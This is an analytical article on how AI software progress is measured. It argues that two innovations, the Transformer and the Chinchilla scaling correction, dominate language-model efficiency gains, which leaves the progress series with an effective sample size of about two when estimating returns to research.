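# Large, rare algorithmic improvements and the effective sample size of AI progress series

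## How AI software progress is measured and turned into an estimate of research returns

AI software progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, due to better algorithms or data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Gains from software multiply gains from hardware. For example, a laboratory with ten times the chips and software that needs a tenth of the operations can train as if it had a hundred times the chips. Researchers call the product of hardware and software gains "effective compute".

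Forecasters also use rates of software progress to estimate how much faster software would improve with more research. This estimate helps them judge whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate their own development.

### Compute-equivalent gains and log gains

The compute-equivalent gain measures an innovation by the factor by which it cuts the compute a model needs to reach the same performance. For example, an innovation that halves the required compute has a gain of 2 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*).

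Suppose one innovation has a gain of 4 and a later one a gain of 2. Together they cut the compute by a factor of 8. Their log gains, the natural logarithms of 4 and 2, are 1.39 and 0.69, which add up to 2.08, the logarithm of 8. On a logarithmic scale, a series that tracks efficiency over ten years is therefore a running sum of the log gains from everything researchers found in that time, and the average annual rate of progress is the total divided by ten. Efficiency that triples every year grows by 1.10 log units a year, and efficiency that rises tenfold every year grows by 2.30.

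Adding up the effects of individual innovations is a simplification, because innovations can strengthen or weaken one another's effects, and some save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Where the series come from

In a fixed-threshold comparison, researchers choose a level of performance and count the compute that successive models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. They trained later networks from public code and counted operations until each one matched it. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which works out at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. Five networks held the record in turn after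 AlexNet:

| Record-holder | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.46 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 | 0.57 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to 3.78, the logarithm of 44. The first step accounts for 39 per cent of this total, and the first two for 63 per cent. The seven-year trend therefore consists of five increments of very unequal size, and Hernandez and Brown list the small number of data points first among their study's major limitations.

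The increments also depend on measurement choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the headline figure would have been 30. A smoother training schedule for the later networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. The series starts at AlexNet, so it excludes any savings AlexNet itself made over earlier methods.

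A regression over many models can measure software progress without comparing models that reach the same score. Ho and colleagues collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their results on standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. The equation lets both inputs become more effective at a constant exponential rate over calendar time, and this rate is the estimate of software progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

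They extrapolated from fits of this kind to a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. They called the extrapolation naive, and the largest gain they observed in their data was less than half that size. The uncertainty is greater than the interval in months suggests, because the two ends of that interval, compounded over nine years, give total gains of about 190 times and about 17 million times.

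More recent estimates have not converged. Anson Ho, the first-named author of that regression, collected them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). His central figures for work that mostly concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, run from 3 times a year to about 20:

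- The 2024 regression gives 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 once Ho had updated the data.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also arrive at 3, with an interval of 2 to 40.
- A 2025 study by Ho and others gives 6, 10 or 20 depending on the method.
- Scher (2025) finds a median of 16 and, all things considered, guesses 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Together, the error bars range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a single study from 2024.

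Ho blames the wide range of estimates mainly on a shortage of good data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover long periods. Many of the estimates come from fitting straight lines to a handful of models of similar ability. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho discards that figure as an obvious outlier.

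The regressions have a different weakness. Ho's assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. Ho concedes that this objection is potentially devastating, but he still defends "several times per year" because different methods and a few direct comparisons of old and new models support it. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it leaves a wide range of possible values for anyone who needs a number to put into a formula.

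### From a rate of progress to a return on research

The usual formula comes from growth economics. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. In the Jones law of motion, the growth rate g of efficiency A depends on the research input I:

g = θ A^(−β) I^λ

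The constant θ sets the overall scale. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the amount of research done at one time. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

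The ratio r = λ/β combines the two exponents into the returns to research effort. A simple estimator of r follows if both efficiency and research input grow exponentially. First take logarithms of the law:

ln g = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Then differentiate with respect to time. Steady exponential growth means that g is constant, so the left side becomes zero. The logarithm of A grows at the rate g_A and the logarithm of I at the rate g_I, which leaves 0 = −β g_A + λ g_I, and therefore:

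r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. When research input grows exponentially, cumulative research soon grows at the same rate, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r each time cumulative research doubles. With each such doubling, efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, using current figures. They take the efficiency figure, a tripling each year, from the 2024 regression. Their research input combines researchers and the compute for experiments, each of which also roughly triples every year. The result is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Using Ho's best guess of tenfold annual efficiency progress instead gives 2.1,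 and the ends of his 80 per cent interval give 0.6 and 3.6.

The estimator is popular because it needs only two average growth rates. It is exact only on a steady exponential path, though Erdil and colleagues show that it also works tolerably when research input rises steadily and λ is large. In other cases it can be very inaccurate. For the chess engine Stockfish, it gives 2.4, while a full statistical fit gives 0.83.

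If efficiency and research input rise together, the data determine the ratio of the exponents λ and β but barely constrain either one separately. Erdil and colleagues give an example using 67 annual figures on US productivity and research. These are so closely correlated that they provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three uncorrelated figures would.

Fitting the whole law takes more data than most fields of software have. The law has three unknown constants, so even without noise an analyst needs at least four dated values of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and solvers for logical satisfiability problems. They combined each rate with broad prior assumptions about the constants. Their median estimates of r range from 1.1 for linear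 programming to 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. For computer vision, their estimate is 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

### Why the value 1 matters

Suppose that AI systems take over all research on AI software and run on a fixed stock of computers. The research input is then the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by a constant amount of compute c, so I = cA. Put into the Jones law, this gives:

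g = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, that is, if r > 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and mathematically, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time. If r < 1, every improvement still adds research capacity, but too little to offset the growing difficulty of the next one, so growth slows. If r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle", terms from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

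The threshold depends on strong assumptions. It applies to the efficiency of running AI systems, which determines how much research a fixed stock of computers can do, but most of the series above measure the efficiency of training them. It also rests on the assumption that thinking is the only input to progress. If progress also depends on large experiments, and software cannot make those much cheaper, an r above 1 will overstate the case for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat r as one of three factors, along with how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software and how strongly research output responds to better AI.

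Even so, much of the debate is about whether the estimate is above or below 1, and published figures fall on both sides. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates between about 0.8 and 4, nearly all with ranges that reach down to 1 or below. His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, which he gets by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 log units a year by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86.

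The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17, and the fourth, 0.09, counts only improvements whose benefit does not depend on the scale of training. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to master new research tasks fast enough. But the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

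The estimate therefore depends on g_A, which is a sum of log gains divided by a number of years. Cunningham and colleagues justify the simple estimator by citing the "smooth, steady historical rate of algorithmic progress". The regression that supplies their figure cannot show that the rate was steady, because it assumes a constant rate. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, testing the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, they found a pronounced difference only at 2017, the year the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, appeared. They warn that the test has little statistical power.

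The number of independent pieces of evidence in such a series depends on how many innovations produced most of the progress. A decade of data would give a fairly good estimate of the average rate of progress if many innovations of similar size contributed. But if a few large ones supplied most of it, hundreds of models may reflect the same few events, and one discovery more or less could have moved r across the threshold.

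## How much of the gain in language models comes from two innovations

Regressions over many models give an average rate of progress but show little about individual innovations. To measure what one innovation contributed, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare the compute they need. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that two innovations accounted for most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. One was the Transformer, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The other was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Their November 2026 revision lowered the totals but did not change this conclusion.

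### Most improvements save little compute in small models

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model to see how much it contributed. They took a modern Transformer and undid several improvements of the past decade, including those to how the model represents word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal values in a workable range, and the optimiser that adjusts the model during training. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next piece of text.

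No single change saved a factor of 4. The Adam optimiser and a better placement of the normalisation step each saved a factor of about 2, and most of the other changes saved less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the four changes that turn a 2017-style Transformer into a modern one together saved only a factor of 1.3, although their separate gains would multiply to about 3.5.

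The whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer saved a factor of about 6.3 in models trained with 10^15 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a typical notable model of 2023 took about ten million times as many to train. Gundlach and colleagues took figures for three further improvements from other studies:

- about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks on each piece of text
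- about 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads

These factors multiply to 60, which is more than 350 times smaller than 22,000. Either the 22,000 figure was badly wrong, or some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and calculates how relevant each is to the one it is processing. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a text at once.

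Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on the same collection of web text. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. For each type, they found the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. Part of the loss is irreducible because no model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of that part and fitted a power law to the rest.

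The fitted exponents were 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times the compute cuts a Transformer's reducible loss by about 19 per cent and an LSTM's by 14 per cent. This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute.

The exponents also determine how fast the gain grows. Suppose that a Transformer trained with compute C_T has the same reducible loss as an LSTM trained with compute C_L. With a and b as constants:

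a C_T^(−0.093) = b C_L^(−0.067)

Solving for the LSTM's compute gives, with another constant k:

C_L = k C_T^(0.093/0.067) = k C_T^1.39

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C_L / C_T = k C_T^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute thus raises its gain over the LSTM by a factor of about 2.4.

The exponent, however, was nearly the same for a modern Transformer and a 2017-style one, and for Transformers trained with Adam and with an older optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the gains from these later improvements as constant factors.

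### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

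Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question in 2022 and concluded that model size and training text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion, with the same training compute. Gopher was trained on only a quarter as much text. Later work traced the error in the 2020 rule to small test models, uncounted parameters and a poorly chosen training schedule.

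Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's equation for loss is correct and worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule. They then calculated the least compute an optimally proportioned model would need to match that loss. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost no gain at 10^19, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. The gain dips because the two rules lead to nearly the same proportions around 10^19 FLOP and diverge again above it.

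This pattern may also explain why the mistake lasted two years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

### The total up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 value of a trend in the training compute of notable models. They call this trend the compute frontier, but the largest training runs used far more: Ho and colleagues put the budgets of frontier models at about 10^25 FLOP. At the lower figure, the gains are as follows:

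| Source of gain | Gain | Log gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer (with Kaplan scaling) | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.1 | 100% |

The first two rows account for 88 per cent of the log gain. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 for 2023. It also extrapolated to the compute frontier of 2025, where it estimated the same two innovations' share at 91 per cent.

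The total gain of 3,360 times from Gundlach and colleagues is smaller than the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.5, but on a logarithmic scale it is 81 per cent as large. That percentage slightly overstates how close the two estimates are, because Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and Ho and colleagues from 2014. Per year, the gains are about 2.1 times and 3 times respectively.

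The 88 per cent is a share of only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues counted, so any gains they missed would lower it. If many small innovations supplied the whole missing factor of 6.5, the Transformer and the scaling correction would still account for just over 70 per cent of the log gain. Because the shares in the table are so unequal, the effective sample size is only about two.

### How a few innovations can produce a smooth curve

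A scale-dependent innovation keeps adding to the measured gain after its discovery for as long as developers keep training larger models, so a series with two large innovations may not show two large steps.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM scales with compute to the power 0.39, so at that rate it rises by about 75 per cent a year. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, this compounds to a factor of 28 without any new idea, although a chart of efficiency over time would appear to show a steady series of discoveries.

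Byrnes imagines a history in which everyone adopts the Transformer in 2018 and nobody improves the algorithms again. Analysts who compare each new model with an LSTM would still record progress every year, because the models grow. The smoothness of the historical trend, which Cunningham and colleagues cite to support their simple estimator, is therefore weak evidence that many innovations contributed.

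Comparing actual models also casts doubt on the idea that discoveries came in a steady stream. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. But the two models have fairly similar designs, and Ho finds it hard to see how their differences could explain a gain that large.

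Using the first version's figures, Forethought compared the extrapolated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, which was 21,400-fold, with the gain if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The rest of the 21,400-fold gain needed larger training runs as well as research, so an estimate of r that credits the whole gain to research is too high.

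One commenter on Byrnes's post observed that if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a regression should find no progress. In practice, though, compute and date rise together so closely that the data separate their effects poorly. Estimates based on benchmark scores have the same problem. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that compute requirements fall equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, because it has too little data to test this.

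### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

A compute-equivalent gain always compares one algorithm with another. If every gain were a constant factor, the choice of reference algorithm would change the total gain but not the growth rate. When gains depend on scale, that choice also changes the growth rate.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. With the revised exponents and compute growing about fourfold a year, the figure is a little over 70 per cent. But their gain over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which run the whole network on every token, stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

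Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate against LSTMs shows how much more compute it would take to keep using a 2012 design. Predicting how much less compute next year's training will need requires a rate measured against today's algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the rate against LSTMs could stay high indefinitely while current models gain no efficiency.

The factor of 352 also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a standard design available in 2012 and left out variants from after 2018. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. The factor therefore measures the gain over an old recurrent network, not over the best one that researchers could eventually have built. Without the Transformer, the field might have achieved part of the gain in another way, though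 probably later.

### How firm the figures are

The largest weakness is the extrapolation. The largest experiments are about five orders of magnitude below 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the result depends heavily on the small difference between two fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by fixing the measured gap at 10^16 FLOP and changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent. The total gain fell to 485 or rose to 35,860, depending on the direction of the change.

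The share of the gain that comes from the two largest innovations varies much less than the total. If the other gains stay the same, the Transformer and the scaling correction supply about 85 per cent of the log gain in the low case and 91 per cent in the high case. So we can learn little from these experiments about the size of the total gain, but we can be fairly confident that these two innovations account for most of the gain from the innovations tested.

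That still assumes that the LSTMs were well trained. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. Similarly, researchers long thought an older optimiser was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until more careful tuning removed most of the difference.

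The regression by Ho and colleagues supports a much smaller role for the Transformer. They estimate its gain at 7.2-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20 per cent of their total log gain, and the gain from Chinchilla scaling at 2- to 4-fold. Across those ranges, the two innovations together would account for 19 to 52 per cent of the log gain, given a total gain of 22,000-fold.

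Part of the disagreement comes from the regression equation, which lowers every Transformer's reducible loss by the same proportion. This makes the compute-equivalent gain almost constant, at 6.6 for 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25. If the true advantage grows with compute, the regression attributes most of that growth to the general time trend. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the scaling exponents change over time. These fitted about as well, so their data cannot show which form is right.

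The Transformer's gain is larger than 7.2 in other direct comparisons. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, who were apparently quoting this result.) Sanderson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023. These figures are more consistent with a gain that grows with scale than with a constant gain of 7, though the central estimate of 352 is still an extrapolation.

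### Other innovations that may depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant gain of 2, which is probably too low for large models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute as a power law. They predicted a gain of over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP.

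The theory is less clear. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense models, counting only active parameters. Under some conditions, adding experts then mainly improves efficiency by a constant factor.

Changing the factor for mixture-of-experts models in Gundlach's table from 2 to 7 would raise the total to nearly 12,000. The share from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling would fall from 88 to about 76 per cent. The series would still be lumpy, because those two innovations and mixture-of-experts models would together supply 97 per cent.

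Small experiments may also have missed other gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) combined better data with a small addition to the Transformer, called Canon layers. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with about a fifteenth of the training compute, measured as model size times training tokens. Most of the architectural benefits did not appear in runs with 1.3 billion parameters, which were far larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues trained. Some improvements that look minor in their ablations could therefore matter more at the frontier.

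Byrnes, who works on AI safety and says he has no experience of training language models, reaches a similar picture from a wider survey. He divides progress into five kinds:

- **Core algorithms.** Apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings, he guesses a combined gain of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New forms of attention let models handle much longer texts. He considers these very important but has no figure for them.
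- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This takes constant work but has a ceiling, since no chip can do more than its maximum number of operations.
- **Data.** He thinks better data raised performance considerably, by an amount he cannot estimate.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Training on human feedback, reasoning and the use of tools change what models can do, and he does not think "efficiency" describes them well.

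A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had ablated only six innovations, while recent Chinese models combine dozens of others. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, reduces the compute needed by about a factor of 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they knew of these methods but aimed to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. Smaller innovations could account for more of the progress since then.

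In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a passage quoted by Byrnes that every leading company regularly finds improvements. These are often small (about 1.2 times), sometimes medium (about 2 times) and occasionally very large (about 10 times). He guessed that together they now amount to around 4 times a year, though Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some hardware gains twice. Even if the figure is right, the improvements Amodei described contribute unequally, because one tenfold improvement has the same log gain as nearly 13 improvements of 1.2 times.

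### Better data

Gundlach's total of 3,360 excludes gains from better training data. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho thinks data may account for most software progress, and he credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay specialist firms very large sums to produce this data. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

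How much of this progress is visible depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and a model trained on mathematics problems may do much better at mathematics without predicting Wikipedia any better. In a discussion headed *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, a reader argued for this reason that data might have contributed little to the 22,000-fold figure, even if it improved performance on tasks. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the team does not claim that data must explain the remaining gap.

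An experiment published in September 2026 measured performance on tasks instead. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were largely independent, so newer data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

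Data accounted for about two thirds of the gain from those two sources, measured on a logarithmic scale. The comparison starts in 2019, after the Transformer, and uses models too small to benefit much from scale-dependent recipes. It is therefore compatible with Gundlach's finding, since data may have mattered more than further changes to the model once the Transformer was in place.

It is harder to tell whether the data gains came in many small steps or a few large ones. The factor of 12.0 averages 1.51 a year over six annual steps, but the steps were uneven. One collection, the Pile, did worse than its predecessor, so the other five steps must have averaged at least 1.64. Each collection also combines many choices about sources and filters, and an annual comparison cannot separate their effects.

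Other comparisons show both small and large gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own collection. Ho's example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a much more abrupt improvement. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a more than 30-fold saving if one ignores the teacher's compute.

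Data gains may also shrink at larger scales. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped when compute was limited but hurt when compute was plentiful, because a large enough model can also learn from poor text. On current evidence, data progress looks less concentrated than architectural progress. Even if a single change produced the whole factor of 12.0, its log gain would be 2.5, less than half of the Transformer's 5.9.

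### Reasoning training as a possible third large innovation

Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much from this training as they would have from ten times the training compute. This is a log gain of 2.3, which would place reasoning between Chinchilla scaling and the Transformer by size of gain.

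The estimate is based on benchmarks of difficult science and mathematics questions, where long reasoning helps most. It also leaves out the extra compute that such models use every time they answer. Forethought thinks this kind of training is probably the largest single improvement of recent years. It suspects that the gain depends on scale too, because training can reward correct solutions only if the model sometimes produces them. Nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with compute.

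## How many independent observations a jump-dominated series contains

If two innovations supplied most of the log gain in language models, the average rate of progress depended on which large innovations happened to arrive and how much compute each saved. In a model where innovations arrive at random, the effective sample size measures this dependence. It is the number of equal, independent innovations that would give an estimate the same relative error as the unequal ones observed.

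### The variance of a sum of random jumps

Suppose that innovations follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Let Λ be the expected number of innovations over the whole period. Each adds a log gain J, drawn independently from the same distribution. The total log gain T is then the sum of a random number of random gains, and it has a compound Poisson distribution. Insurers use the same model for accident claims, which arrive at random and differ in cost.

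The expected total is the expected number of innovations times the average log gain:

E[T] = Λ E[J]

To find the variance, Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, count the events of each size separately. Suppose that innovations with log gain w arrive m times on average. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so this count has variance m. Multiplying a count by w multiplies its variance by w², so innovations of this size contribute w²m to the variance of the total. The counts for different sizes are independent, so their contributions add up:

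Var(T) = Σ w²m = Λ E[J²]

Dividing by the square of the expected total gives the relative variance:

Var(T) / E[T]² = E[J²] / (Λ E[J]²)

If all innovations were the same size, the relative variance would be 1/Λ, where Λ is the expected number of innovations, so a hundred expected innovations would give a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Unequal sizes raise the relative variance, because squaring the sizes gives large innovations extra weight. Bohm and Zech give several examples with 50 expected events. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, the total is only as precise as a count of 25 equal events. If four fifths of the events have size 1 and one fifth have size 10, it is as precise as a count of about 19 equal events.

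An analyst has a single history and does not know the true averages, so observed values have to replace them. *Analysis of distorted measurements* (2016), another work on particle physics, estimates the variance of such a sum by adding up the squares of the observed sizes. The observed total replaces the expected total. The estimated relative variance is then ΣJ²/(ΣJ)², and its inverse is the effective sample size:

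n_eff = (ΣJ)² / ΣJ²

The relative standard error is 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. For the five record-holding image-recognition networks that followed AlexNet, the log gains add up to 3.78, and so do their squares. The effective sample size is therefore 3.8 rather than 5, and the relative standard error is 51 per cent.

### Relatives of the formula

The formula is simpler in terms of shares. If s is an innovation's share of the total log gain, then:

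n_eff = 1 / Σs²

The statistician Leslie Kish published the same expression in 1965 for surveys that weight some respondents more than others. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of firms' squared market shares. Its inverse is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) traces the formula through several other fields, including ecology, where it measures species diversity.

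If you pick two small pieces of the total log gain at random, the chance that both came from the same innovation is Σs². If that chance is one half, the effective sample size is 2.

Small innovations barely affect the effective sample size once a few large ones dominate. *MDRefine* (2024), which describes software for molecular simulations, gives the example of a sample with many weights of 1 and a few very large, equal weights. If the large weights make up nearly all of the total, the effective sample size is close to the number of large weights.

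Other measures of diversity give somewhat different answers. One takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares, and another divides 1 by the largest share. Martino and Elvira show that these belong to the same family as Kish's formula and differ in how much weight they give small shares. Kish's formula is the appropriate one for a sum of random jumps because it uses the squares of the shares, which determine the variance.

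### The language-model series

Gundlach and colleagues do not calculate an effective sample size, but their decomposition of progress up to 2023 supplies the shares: 72 per cent for the Transformer, 16 per cent for the scaling correction and 12 per cent for everything else. This gives:

Σs² = 0.72² + 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.518 + 0.026 + 0.014 = 0.558

The effective sample size is 1/0.558, or 1.8, and the relative standard error is √0.558, or 75 per cent.

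Counting "everything else" as one innovation makes little difference. It gives an effective sample size of 1.7. Splitting that 28 per cent into thousands of tiny steps could not raise the figure above 1/0.518, or 1.9, because the Transformer's share alone contributes 0.518 to the sum.

A larger correction comes from the gap between this decomposition and the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The unexplained factor of 6.5 has a log gain of 1.87, which raises the total from 8.13 to 10.0. Suppose that this remainder and "everything else" both consist of steps so small that their squares are negligible. Only the two large innovations then contribute to the sum of squares:

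n_eff = 10.0² / (5.86² + 1.31²) = 100 / 36.1 = 2.8

Adding nearly two log units of perfectly smooth progress thus adds only one effective observation. The relative standard error is still 60 per cent.

The size of the Transformer's gain matters much more than the treatment of small innovations, as these variants show:

| Assumption | Effective sample size | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
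| Gundlach's central figures | 1.8 | 75% |
| Exponent gap 25% smaller (total gain 485) | 2.1 | 69% |
| Exponent gap 25% larger (total gain 35,860) | 1.6 | 80% |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 7 instead of 2 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Total of 22,000, with the rest in tiny steps | 2.8 | 60% |
| Ho's Transformer gain of 7.2, with the rest in twofold steps | 10 | 31% |
| Ho's Transformer gain of 7.2, with the rest in tiny steps | 20 | 23% |

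The last two rows also use the total of 22,000 and set the gain from the scaling correction at 3, the middle of the 2- to 4-fold range that Ho and colleagues give. The series could contain ten or twenty effective observations if the Transformer's gain is as small as the regression estimates, but only about two if it is as large as direct comparisons suggest.

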